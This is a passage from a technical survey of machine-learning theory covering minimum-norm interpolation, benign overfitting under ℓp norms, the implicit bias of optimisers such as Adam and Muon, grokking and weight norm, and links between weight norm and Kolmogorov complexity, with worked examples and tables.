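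Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, show that norms between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ can do better than either. Their features are independent standard normal variables, and the target has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1. For n data points, d features and p strictly between 1 and 2, the excess risk is at most of the order of the larger of

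σ^(4−2p)·q^p·d^(2p−2)/n^p and σ²·n·exp(κq)/(q·d),

where q = p/(p − 1) and κ is a constant. The first term is the error from missed signal, and it falls as p approaches 1. The second is the error from fitting the noise, and it rises as p approaches 1, because q then goes to infinity.

If d = n² and p = 1.1, the error shrinks like n^(−0.7), ignoring logarithmic factors. For ℓ₁ it shrinks only like 1/log n, and for ℓ₂ it doesn't shrink. With p even closer to 1, the rate approaches 1/n, which is close to the best any method can achieve, even one that doesn't fit the labels exactly.

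These rates are of little use for datasets of ordinary size. The theorem requires p to be at least 1 plus a constant divided by log log d, but it does not give the constant, and log log d is only about 2.1 for 5,000 features. Donhauser and colleagues therefore ran simulations with n = 100 and d = 5,000. The ℓ₁ norm had the lowest error without noise, but a p between 1 and 2 did best when the noise variance was 1.

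They found the same shift in a leukaemia dataset with 7,070 features and 72 examples. The ℓ₁ norm gave the best classifier on the original labels, but after they randomly flipped some labels, a p between 1 and 2 was best. A third test used 500 MNIST images and varied the depth of a convolutional kernel. The shallowest kernel did best on clean labels and one of medium depth did best on noisy labels. They interpret greater depth as weakening the inductive bias, but that is a conjecture.

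The ℓ₁ norm does badly here only because the predictor must fit the training data exactly. With a tuned ℓ₁ penalty (the lasso), the error for a target with s nonzero weights is of the order σ²·s·log(d)/n, or about 0.09σ² in the example with one nonzero weight. Donhauser and colleagues recommend regularised methods for noisy data.

### When other norms make noise harmless

The result of Barzilai and Shamir that overfitting can be benign without normally distributed inputs covers every ℓp norm with p above 1, including ℓ∞. The coordinates of the inputs must be independent, with mean zero and few extreme values, and the noise must be similar. In the simplest version, the target depends only on a few strong coordinates, and m weak coordinates share the same small variance s². With one strong coordinate, the excess risk goes to zero if

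s²·m^(2/q) is far below n, and n is far below m^(2/q) or m, whichever is smaller.

As before, q = p/(p − 1). The table applies this to 100 training points, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Norm | The number of weak coordinates must far exceed | With a million weak coordinates, the variance of each must be far below |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1.25 | 100,000 | 0.4 |
| p = 1.5 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| p = 2 | 100 | 0.0001 |
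| p = ∞ | 100 | 0.0000000001 |

Minimum-ℓₚ-norm interpolation needs an enormous number of weak coordinates to dilute the noise when p is close to 1. When p is large, small weights on all the weak coordinates add very little to the norm, so those coordinates also absorb signal unless their variance is tiny.

In the proof, all these norms lead to nearly the same calculation. As in the ℓ₂ case, the weak coordinates fit the residuals that the strong ones leave. For p above 1, the smallest norm of the weak coordinates' weights that fit a given set of residuals is close to the Euclidean length of those residuals divided by a constant. Minimising the total norm therefore gives the strong coordinates nearly the same weights as ordinary least squares would.

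This can fail for ℓ₁, as in the earlier counterexample with random signs. That example has so many weak coordinates that every possible pattern of signs across the n training points occurs. Fitting the residuals with the weak coordinates then adds the largest residual divided by s to the ℓ₁ norm, so the strong coordinate gets the weight that minimises the largest residual.

Suppose a weight's true value is 0 and five noisy estimates of it are −1, 0, 0, 0 and 5. Least squares gives their mean, 0.8, but minimising the largest residual gives the midpoint of the extremes, 2. With more data the mean gets closer to 0, but for the noise distribution in the theorem, the midpoint does not.

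This is an existence proof, not a prediction about real data. It requires more than 2n·2ⁿ coordinates, which is about 20,000 for n = 10 data points and a 33-digit number for n = 100. The lower bound on the excess risk exceeds the noise variance only when there are more than about 8,100 data points.

In another example from Barzilai and Shamir, each input is a number z between 0 and π, expanded into 2,000 features cos(jz)/j. The 75 labels are cos(3z) plus noise of variance 0.1. In their plot of the fitted functions, the ℓ₁ interpolator is clearly worse than the ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ interpolators. This is striking because the target is as sparse as possible, using only the third feature.

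The example illustrates the failure of ℓ₁, but their theorems do not cover it because all 2,000 features depend on the same number. It also does not show that ℓ₂ is harmless. With these features, the squared ℓ₂ norm of the weights is proportional to the integral of the squared slope, so the ℓ₂ fit is close to the piecewise linear fit from the previous section, whose excess risk does not go to zero.

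*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) allows more extreme values. For ℓₚ norms with p between 1 and 2, its theorem requires only a finite fourth moment for the noise, and finite moments slightly above order 2p/(p − 1) for each input coordinate. That order is 4 for ℓ₂ but 22 for p = 1.1, so the theorem restricts outliers in the inputs more tightly as the norm gets closer to ℓ₁.

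### Exact fits that jump from perfect to useless

Even without noise, a small change in the norm can determine whether an exact fit predicts anything. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, construct a family of norms where this happens. There are far more features (p) than data points (n), and the target has k weights of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. They set k close to n/(2 log(p/n)), which is about the largest k for which minimising the ℓ₁ norm still recovers the target. For 1,000 data points and 100,000 features, k is about 109.

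Their norm splits the weight vector b into a sum u + v and charges each part differently,

‖u‖₁ + (c/κ)·‖v‖∞,

using whichever split is cheapest. The number c depends on n and p and is about 26,300 in this example. The adjustable number κ makes the second part cheaper as it rises.

There are two natural ways to fit the labels. The sparse fit is the target itself, which has norm 109. The dense fit uses all 100,000 weights at a size of about 0.0041 each, so its norm is 26,300·0.0041/κ, or about 109/κ. This is 121 if κ is 0.9, so the sparse fit has the smaller norm, but it falls to 99 if κ is 1.1, which makes the dense fit's norm smaller.

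Kur and colleagues prove that, as n and p grow, the minimum-norm fit recovers the target for any fixed κ below 1. When κ is above 1, its error is the same as that of always predicting zero. Training error goes to zero in both cases. Yet the norms for κ = 0.9 and κ = 1.1 differ by at most 22% on any weight vector.

The jump is so sensitive to κ because the target is at the limit of what ℓ₁ can recover. By the same comparison, a target with a quarter as many nonzero weights would have an ℓ₁ norm of 27, against about 54/κ for the dense fit, so the sparse fit would have the smaller norm up to κ = 2. The instability is real, but it depends on a target chosen to produce it.

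Kur and colleagues also ask how much test error changes in the last step from a nearly exact fit to an exact one, when n and p are of similar size. With noisy labels, the last step raises test error for both ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. For norms strictly between them, it lowers test error even with noise, provided the target is sparse enough and the features sufficiently outnumber the data. If the target's weights are normally distributed rather than sparse, the last step raises test error for every norm from ℓ₁ up to, but not including, ℓ₂.

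They tested these predictions on diagonal linear networks, which are linear predictors whose weights are products of trainable numbers,

β = u₊v₊ − u₋v₋,

multiplied coordinate by coordinate. Gradient descent on such a network does not generally find the ℓ₂ solution. A product of two small numbers grows slowly at first, so a small start favours a few large weights, much like ℓ₁. A large start gives something close to ℓ₂.

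With 2,000 data points and 10,000 features, test error improved more late in training when the initial weights were small and when the target was sparser, as the theory predicts. The label noise had a standard deviation of 0.03.

In the last experiment, Kur and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on modular arithmetic, such as addition on a clock face. These networks can fit the training data long before they predict well, a delay called grokking that researchers have also linked to weight decay. Kur and colleagues varied a factor that multiplies the network's output. The late improvement in prediction was larger when the factor was smaller, which they call qualitatively consistent with a stronger preference for sparsity. This is weak evidence about norms, because nobody has yet identified the representation in which a transformer's solution to this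 task would be sparse.

### Which optimisers favour which norms

People usually choose a norm only implicitly when they train a model, by choosing an optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. Different optimisers correspond to different measures of step size. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, in the direction that lowers the error. Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, behaves similarly because it divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. Muon, a newer optimiser used for language models, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and makes all the nonzero singular values of each update equal.

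The table lists the correspondences that theorists have proved. In classification, "favours" means that the weights approach the direction of the solution to a hard-margin support vector machine that uses the favoured norm instead of the Euclidean one. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm is the ℓ₂ norm of its entries.

| Method | Norm it favours | Setting of the proof |
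|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | ℓ₂ | Linear regression |
| Mirror descent from zero | The ℓp norm built into the method, for p strictly between 1 and ∞ | Linear regression |
| Gradient descent | ℓ₂ | Linear and some neural-network classifiers |
| Sign descent, and Adam without its stability constant | ℓ∞ | Linear and some neural-network classifiers |
| Muon with exact singular values | Spectral | Linear and some neural-network classifiers |
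| Muon as implemented | Frobenius | Linear classifiers with two classes |

The stability constant is a tiny number that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. Mirror descent takes its steps in transformed weights, and the transformation determines the norm.

The results for Adam, sign descent and Muon do not automatically carry over to regression. Suppose the inputs are (3, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, −0.5), with labels 4 and 2. Sign descent on the squared error, started from zero with very small steps, ends near (1.41, 1.78, −0.44), whose largest weight is 1.78. The weights (1.5, 1.5, −1) also fit exactly, with a largest weight of 1.5. Sign descent misses this solution because the third weight first increases and then has to reverse, so it ends near −0.44 instead of reaching −1.

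*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the classification results from linear models to certain networks. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes the common ReLU, and multiplying all the weights by a constant must multiply the output by a fixed power of that constant. The results also assume that the learning rate decays suitably and that the direction of the weights converges. Even then, the limit is guaranteed only to be a stationary point of the norm-minimisation problem, so it may not have the smallest norm.

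Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits in 2,048 MNIST images. As predicted, normalised gradient descent reached the largest margin in the ℓ₂ norm, sign descent with momentum and Adam reached the largest margins in the ℓ∞ norm, and Muon reached the largest in the spectral norm. The pattern also held for ReLU networks. They leave open when choosing an optimiser this way improves predictions on new data.

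Small details of an optimiser can change which norm it minimises. Muon approximately equalises the gradient's singular values by dividing the gradient by its norm plus a constant of 10⁻⁷, then applying a polynomial five times. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove that for linear classifiers with two classes and small enough steps, this version of Muon reaches the same solution as gradient descent. Late in training, the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant, so these steps no longer equalise the singular values and the update is nearly proportional to the gradient.

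In the simplest example, the only training input is a 2-by-2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The ratio of the two diagonal weights is 1 in the spectral solution and 2 in the Frobenius solution, and it approached 2 in the experiments. Without the constant, five rounds of the polynomial give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither solution.

Whether Adam's stability constant matters in practice depends on when training stops. Gronich and Vardi leave it out because it is typically negligible throughout real training. A proof about the limit of infinite training may therefore describe a stage that real models never reach.

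### Does the optimiser's norm affect accuracy?

Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *From Geometry to Generalization*, study linear classifiers in which each class has its own weight vector and the inputs of a class scatter around its mean. They prove that if the class means and the scatter have no preferred direction, normalising the update of each class's weight vector separately gives higher accuracy than Adam or Muon in high dimensions.

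With this row normalisation, each weight vector ends up pointing towards its class mean. Adam replaces the mean with the signs of its coordinates, which turns the weight vector by about 37 degrees on average. Muon turns it by about 21 degrees when there are twice as many classes as dimensions. In simulations with 60 classes in 20 dimensions, row normalisation beat both on all 30 random datasets. It also gave the best predictions in an experiment that retrained only the output layer of a small language model.

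Adam can do better than row normalisation when the class means and the noise both vary most along the same coordinate axes, because equalising the coordinates reduces the influence of the noisy ones. Rotating all the inputs at random restores the advantage of row normalisation, even though it changes no distances or angles in the data. Kim and colleagues prove these results for training on the whole dataset at once, but for Adam with small batches they analyse only an approximation.

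For a linear model about which little is known, the ℓ₂ norm is the most defensible default. The minimum-ℓ₂-norm solution does not depend on the choice of axes, though it does depend on the scale of the inputs. Gradient descent from zero finds it without further tuning, and the theory of its errors is the most complete. If the coordinates are meaningful and only a few of them matter, ℓ₁ is a better choice for clean labels, and a tuned ℓ₁ penalty is better for noisy ones. Held-out data can be used to choose between norms, but training error and the size of the norm cannot, because every candidate fits exactly and each has the smallest size under its own norm.

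## Weight norm and generalisation in neural networks

A linear predictor trained from zero weights reaches the exact fit with the smallest weights. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, because the weights of one layer multiply those of the next. The exact fits then form a curved set instead of a flat one, and training usually can't start at zero because the gradient there is also zero. Theorists have therefore asked whether training still finds exact fits of small norm, and whether a small norm is why trained networks predict well.

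### Classifiers drift towards a large margin

Most classification networks are trained with the cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger outputs lower the loss further, so the norm of the weights grows without limit and only their direction can converge.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. For two classes with labels 1 and −1, the normalised margin of a network f with weights θ is

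minₙ yₙf(xₙ) / ‖θ‖^L,

the output on the least secure training example after the effect of the weights' size has been divided out. Lyu and Li prove that a smoothed version of this margin never decreases once the training loss is low enough to guarantee 100% training accuracy. According to Gronich and Vardi, the smoothed and true margins differ by at most about log(m)/‖θ‖^L for m training examples, so the difference vanishes as the weights grow.

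A larger normalised margin means a smaller norm for the same outputs. Maximising it is therefore the same as finding the smallest weights that give every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side, which is the support vector machine's problem applied to a network. Lyu and Li show that every direction in which the weights can settle is a stationary point of this problem, meaning that it satisfies the standard first-order conditions for an optimum. Unlike a linear classifier, a network can have stationary points that do not have the smallest norm.

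Training can fit the data without finding the smallest weight norm. For example, a network might have two hidden ReLU units and two training inputs, (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1), both with label 1. If each unit starts out pointing along a different input, it outputs zero on the other input, so only its own input updates it and its direction never changes. Fitting both labels this way requires a squared weight norm of 3.98. A single unit pointing along (1, 1) can fit both with a squared norm of 3.14, but no small change to the two-unit solution lowers its norm while still fitting the data. On the new input (1, −2), the two-unit solution outputs 1.19 and the single-unit solution outputs 0.

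*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) proves for one class of ReLU networks that a stationary point is at least a local optimum. The proof replaces each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with their product, which makes the problem convex near that point. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) works out the limit of training for a very small network and verifies the stationarity conditions directly.

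Lyu and Li prove that the weight norm grows slowly, like (log t)^(1/L) with training time t. In a three-layer network (L = 3), going from a thousand steps to a million increases the norm by only about 26%. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs with a constant step size, and the normalised margin was still rising at the end. Increasing the step size as the loss fell made the final margin nearly seven times larger. Longer training also increased the distance from images to the decision boundary, on both training and test data. This is evidence about robustness to small changes in the input, but the theorem does not cover test accuracy.

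### A case in which every norm grows

With squared loss, a network can match its labels with finite weights, so the question is again which exact fit training reaches. Researchers often study this in matrix factorisation, where a linear network with several layers, W = W_L⋯W₁, learns to reproduce the known entries of a matrix. The unknown entries serve as test data. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent from small initial weights finds the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values.

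Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, give a counterexample with a 2-by-2 matrix whose off-diagonal entries are 1, bottom-right entry is 0, and top-left entry a is unknown. The table shows how exact fits change with a. The last column is a continuous version of the rank. It equals 2 when the two singular values are equal and approaches 1 as one becomes much larger than the other.

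| Unknown entry a | Singular values | Frobenius norm | Smoothed rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 1.73 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.10 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.01 | 1.001 |

The nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms are all smallest at a = 0. Minimising any other norm also keeps a bounded, whereas reducing the rank requires a to grow without limit.

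In at least half of all random starts, training moves W towards low rank while its norm grows. Every exact fit has determinant a·0 − 1·1 = −1, but with very small steps and suitably balanced starting weights, the determinant of W never changes sign during training. If it starts positive, the product of the diagonal entries must stay above the product of the off-diagonal ones. As the off-diagonal entries approach 1 and the bottom-right entry falls to 0.01, a has to rise to about 100. Razin and Cohen prove that every norm of W then grows at least in proportion to one over the square root of the training loss. The norm of the network's weights must also grow, because half the sum of the squared weights in a two-layer factorisation is never less than the nuclear norm of W.

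The divergence depends on the zero in the corner, since no rank-1 matrix has these three entries. If the known corner entry is 0.1, a rank-1 matrix with a = 10 fits. Training from a start with positive determinant ends with a at 10 or more, while the exact fit with the smallest Frobenius norm still has a = 0. The norms now stay finite, but training doesn't minimise them. Razin and Cohen propose that training is better described as favouring low rank than as minimising any norm. They found a similar tendency in tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a type of non-linear network, but only hypothesise that it extends to practical networks.

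### How close ReLU networks come

A ReLU unit adds another complication, because an example that gives the unit a negative input stops affecting its weights. Consider one unit, max(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, 0), with label 1 for the input (1, 0) and label −1 for (0, 1). The unit can't output −1, so its closest possible output for the second example is 0, and the smallest weights that fit both examples this well are (1, 0). Gradient descent from (0.01, 0.01) with a step size of 0.5 moves the second weight to −0.495 in one step. The second example now gives the unit a negative input, so that weight stops changing, and training ends at (1, −0.495). For the new input (0, −1), this unit predicts 0.495, whereas the unit with the smallest weights predicts 0.

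Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, measure this kind of gap for models with one or two ReLU units. Earlier work had settled two extreme cases. If the training inputs are exactly perpendicular, training finds the minimum-norm solution. For arbitrary inputs, no general rule describes where a single unit ends up, although it moves at most twice as far from its start as it needs to. Lai and colleagues consider random inputs in so many dimensions that they are nearly perpendicular. For n examples and inputs of total variance V, they prove that the final weights are at a distance of order

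√(n/V)

from the minimum-norm solution, and that this distance is not zero. For 100 examples and a million coordinates of variance 1, it is about 0.01, ignoring constants.

The two solutions are very close in absolute terms, as Lai and colleagues say, but the minimum-norm solution is also very short. Fitting 50 labels of size 1 with nearly perpendicular inputs of squared length one million takes weights of length about 0.007. The formula doesn't show that the gap shrinks relative to the length of the minimum-norm solution as the dimension grows. The theorem also requires the number of dimensions to exceed a large multiple of n², which is far more than most datasets have.

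### When a network learns features

Very wide networks can train in two regimes. In the kernel regime, each weight hardly moves, and the network behaves like a linear model whose features were fixed at the start. In the feature-learning regime, the features change during training. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) compares gradient descent in these regimes with training under a vanishingly small penalty. In the kernel regime, gradient descent reaches the exact fit closest to the starting weights, and so does training with a penalty on the squared distance from those weights as the penalty shrinks to zero. In the feature-learning regime, the two methods reach different limits.

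A simple example is the network θ₁θ₂x with one training input, x = 1, and label 1. The parameters that fit this point exactly form the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps θ₁² − θ₂² constant, so we can calculate its endpoint. The table shows this calculation for a start at (2, −1).

| Training | Final weights | Weight norm | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (1.82, 0.55) | 1.90 | 1.56 |
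| Vanishing penalty on distance from the start | (2.28, 0.44) | 2.32 | 1.47 |
| Vanishing penalty on the weight norm | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2.24 |

Gradient descent alone minimises neither quantity. Any penalty, however weak, moves the weights along the curve, because the training loss is constant along it. A weaker penalty only moves them more slowly.

All three results compute the same function, x, so they differ in weights but not in predictions. In larger networks, moving along the set of exact fits can change predictions on new inputs. Whittle and colleagues expect a pull towards zero to do the most harm in pretrained networks, because it can erase useful information already held in the starting weights. They instead propose penalising the squared length of the path that the weights travel. Under idealised training, this has the same effect as early stopping, and it showed the predicted advantages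 in their experiments on images and text.

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* that proofs of this kind cover only simple models. They suggest estimating the hidden penalty from a trained network instead. If training ends where the loss still has a slope, the hidden penalty must have an equal and opposite slope there, and one can fit a formula to it. The method recovered known penalties on the weight norm in test cases, including the one that early stopping produces in linear regression. They also used it to estimate how far dropout, which disables random units during training, acts like a penalty on squared weights in deep networks. A good match doesn't prove that the fitted penalty would reproduce the original network, so they recommend retraining with that penalty as a check.

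### Small weights as a preference for few bends

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, work out what a small weight norm implies about the function computed by a network with one input and one hidden layer of unlimited width. Each hidden unit contributes v·max(wx + b, 0). Multiplying w and b by a positive constant and dividing v by the same constant leaves this contribution unchanged, so v² + w² is smallest when |v| = |w|, where half of it equals |v||w|. Minimising the sum of the squared weights is therefore equivalent to minimising the sum of |v||w| over the hidden units, which favours few active units just as the ℓ₁ norm favours few nonzero weights.

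For a function f, the smallest possible value of half the sum of the squared weights is

max(∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|).

The integral is the total change in slope. The biases b are not penalised, and penalising them would change the result. For the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the function 1 − |x − 1| fits exactly and bends once, from slope 1 to slope −1, so its integral is 2. A piecewise linear fit that rises to 2 halfway between the first two points has slopes of 4, −2 and −1, so its integral is 7.

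Joining neighbouring points with straight segments always gives a minimum-norm fit, but often not the only one. Where the slope has to fall from 2 to 1, it can fall at one point or gradually, with the same total change. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points with a tiny penalty. Both reached the lowest possible cost of 4.35, but their functions were visibly different. The weight norm alone therefore doesn't determine the predictions. With noisy labels, the straight-segment fit also has the lasting excess risk described earlier for interpolation on a line.

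*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) extends the formula to several inputs. The smallest weight norm needed to represent a function then depends on integrals of its high-order derivatives over all hyperplanes in the input space. In d dimensions, this norm is finite if the function has more than d + 1 derivatives that are integrable over the whole space, so this condition requires more smoothness as the dimension increases.

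### A simple rule that small weights miss

Contrary to theorists' hopes, the R-norm can fail to help networks find simple structure in many dimensions, such as a label that depends on the input only through one weighted sum of its coordinates. Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2022) show this in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias* by studying parity, where each input has d coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and the label is their product. This label depends only on the sum of the coordinates, so a zigzag function of that sum fits perfectly.

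But the zigzag has a large norm. For d = 100 it has to reverse direction 99 times, and its total change of slope, which the norm measures, is about 2,000. An average of many small bumps fits the data with a smaller norm. Each bump belongs to one pattern of signs and is nonzero only for inputs that agree with that pattern in exactly half of their coordinates. Every input falls under about 8% of the bumps, so the average, suitably scaled, reproduces every label. Its norm is about 500, although it varies in a huge number of directions. As d increases, the zigzag's norm grows like d^1.5, while the smallest norm of any fit grows like d. Minimising the norm therefore favours the more complicated function even when the training data contain every possible input.

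With fewer training examples, this preference ruins the predictions. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that memorising n random examples takes a norm of at most about 4n√(ln d)/d, for n up to some fixed fraction of d². Any function whose root-mean-square error is below 1 − α must have a norm of at least αd/8. While n is much smaller than d²/√(log d), memorising therefore takes a smaller norm than learning anything useful, and with probability at least one half the minimum-norm fit is hardly better than predicting zero. Other methods can identify the parity exactly from a number of examples proportional to d. The minimum-norm network is guaranteed to succeed with about d³ examples, once its outputs are limited to the range from −1 to 1. Whether it succeeds with between d² and d³ examples is an open question.

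The constants in the lower bound matter in moderate dimensions. For d = 100, the bound is informative only up to about 70 examples, which is too few for any method to learn much. For d = 10,000 with 50,000 examples, it shows that the minimum-norm fit has an error of at least 0.9, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Ardeshir and colleagues do not consider how hard it would be to train such a network, so the error is due to minimising the norm rather than to any difficulty in training.

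### Grokking as norm reduction

The strongest evidence that a smaller weight norm improves predictions comes from grokking. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition with weight decay. It soon fitted the training data perfectly but predicted poorly on sums it had not seen, and its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only much later. Liu and colleagues suggested that weight decay slowly moved the network from a poor exact fit to a better one with smaller weights.

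Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a version of this idea. They consider gradient descent with very small steps and a penalty of λ/2 times the squared weight norm. As λ goes to zero, training splits into two phases. The weights first follow the path they would take without the penalty, until the loss stops falling. Then, at times of order 1/λ, they start to drift along the set of solutions with equal loss, in the direction that reduces the norm fastest.

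The running example from linear regression behaves this way. With input (3, 4), label 10 and starting weights (4, −3), training without a penalty ends at (5.2, −1.4). Weight decay then multiplies the null-space part of the weights by e^(−λt), while the training prediction stays close to 10.

| Time after the first fit | Weights | Norm | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5.2, −1.4) | 5.39 | 5.2 |
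| 1/λ | (2.67, 0.50) | 2.72 | 2.67 |
| 3/λ | (1.40, 1.45) | 2.02 | 1.40 |
| limit | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 1.2 |

With λ = 0.001, the fit takes well under one unit of time and the drift takes thousands.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) reaches the same conclusion by a geometric argument. Near the set of exact fits, the gradient of the training loss is almost perpendicular to that set, so it keeps the weights close to the set but barely moves them along it. Weight decay can then move them along the set. Musat tested this on small two-layer networks learning modular addition, comparing each weight update with the direction that would reduce the norm fastest without changing the fit. The two matched most closely while test accuracy was rising. Musat also derived a formula for how the first layer changes after memorisation. Simulating it reproduced both the delay before generalisation and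 the circular arrangement of numbers that these networks use to solve the task.

Boursier and colleagues tested the account on problems with a known answer. In one test, they gave a two-layer factorisation half of the entries of a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3. Training loss was nearly zero by time 1, but the learned matrix still had many large singular values and predicted the hidden entries poorly. By time 10,000, with λ = 0.001, all but three singular values had decayed towards zero and the factorisation had recovered the true matrix. A small weight norm should produce this result, because the smallest squared norm of the weights for a given product is twice the product's nuclear norm. In another test, a network of 100 ReLU units was trained on ten points from a function made of three ReLU units. It first fitted the points with a ragged curve and later with a curve that had few bends, as the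 formula of Savarese and colleagues predicts.

Unlike the 2018 kernel experiments, these experiments follow one model as its norm decreases while it still fits the same labels exactly. They also differ from Razin and Cohen's counterexample, in which the same kind of factorisation makes every norm grow. That example has no weight decay, and the theorem of Boursier and colleagues does not cover it because they assume that the weights would stay bounded without a penalty.

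But the theorem implies nothing about test error, and the experiments use targets that the norm favours. Musat's simplest model learns addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Its two weights first reach (0, 2), which doubles the second number, and weight decay then moves them to (1, 1), which adds any two numbers correctly. Both rules fit the example. If doubling the second number were the true rule, weight decay would have moved the model away from the correct solution.

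Boursier and colleagues acknowledge that others have observed grokking without weight decay in classification, though later and less abruptly. They know of no such case in regression. The growing margin that Lyu and Li describe is one explanation for the classification results. Another account attributes grokking to a late move from the kernel regime to feature learning. This is compatible with the account based on a falling norm, because in these experiments the norm falls while the features change. That also makes it hard to tell which of the two improves the predictions. The drift towards a smaller norm may also stop at a stationary point that is not the smallest-norm exact fit, and the theorem does not cover classifiers whose weights grow forever.

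### Networks drawn at random

If small weights or gradient descent were essential for good generalisation, networks that fit the training data by chance should predict worse than trained ones. One can test this by drawing all the weights at random repeatedly until a network fits the data exactly. According to the volume hypothesis, such networks generalise well because solutions that generalise well take up far more of the weight space than those that generalise badly. Chiang and colleagues found that randomly drawn networks predicted about as well as trained ones, and better as they got wider. Peleg and Hein found flaws in that comparison, and in their own experiments the random networks did worse than trained ones, most clearly when the networks were wide.

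Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, answer the question for matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. Width and depth have opposite effects. As the layers get wider, randomly drawn weights that fit the measurements become no better at predicting new ones than weights drawn without regard to the data. This holds for linear layers and for activations such as tanh, where flipping the input's sign flips the output's sign. Gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the matrix in well-studied cases of this problem, so the training method matters here.

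The result is easiest to understand for very wide networks, which produce a random matrix whose entries are nearly independent normal variables. Matching some measurements then gives no information about measurements in perpendicular directions, so a random exact fit resembles the minimum-norm matrix plus a random null-space part. In linear regression, as shown earlier, that part adds its squared length to the expected error.

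Depth has the opposite effect to width. For linear layers with normally distributed weights, Alexander and colleagues prove that random draws that fit the data generalise better as the number of layers grows, and perfectly in the limit. A product of many random matrices usually has one singular value much larger than the rest, so deep random networks tend towards low rank even before they are fitted to data. In experiments, random draws generalised better with more depth and worse with more width, while gradient descent did well throughout.

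The depth theorem is hard to explain in terms of norms. Alexander and colleagues rescale the weights so that the final matrix always has norm 1, which keeps deep products from vanishing or exploding. All the candidate matrices therefore have the same norm, yet the deep ones still predict better. This agrees with Razin and Cohen's view that rank can matter where norm doesn't. The theorems cover only matrix factorisation, so they don't resolve the conflicting experiments on ordinary networks.

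### Weight norm and program length

In a kernel's function space, a small norm and a short program are different kinds of simplicity. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that they nearly coincide for one family of networks. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal computer. The networks are transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, with a memory that grows at each step, so they can carry out any computation. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed precision δ, up to some maximum size. For any p ≥ 1, the smallest weights θ that compute a function satisfy

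‖θ‖ₚᵖ/δᵖ ≈ K/log₂K,

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. For p = 2, the left side is the squared Euclidean norm divided by δ².

This is possible because the weights have fixed precision. Every nonzero weight is at least δ in size, so the left side is at least the number of nonzero weights. With real-valued weights, a network could often reduce its squared norm by splitting one connection into many tiny ones, but here δ limits how small those connections can be.

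The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A network with N nonzero weights can be written as a program that lists the positions and values of those weights. Each position takes about log₂N bits, so the program has about N·log₂N bits, and a function of complexity K therefore needs at least about K/log₂K weights. In the other direction, Musat stores the program's bits in the positions of the nonzero entries of a large, mostly zero weight matrix. Each position carries about log₂K bits, so roughly K/log₂K weights of size δ are enough. One circuit reads the stored program, and another of fixed size runs it. The reading circuit grows with the program, but more slowly than the number of weights that store it.

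For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but Musat's construction would use about 375,000 to store those bits. Even for a trillion bits, the construction would use about twice as many weights as the formula gives.

Turning networks into programs also gives a generalisation guarantee. A network of small norm corresponds to a short program, few short programs exist, and an inaccurate one is unlikely to fit many examples by chance. If a network fits n random examples exactly and halts on every input, its error rate is, with high probability, at most about N·log₂N/n, where N is now ‖θ‖ₚᵖ/δᵖ, ignoring smaller terms. For N = 1,000 and a million examples, this is about 1%. The bound doesn't depend on how many weights are zero.

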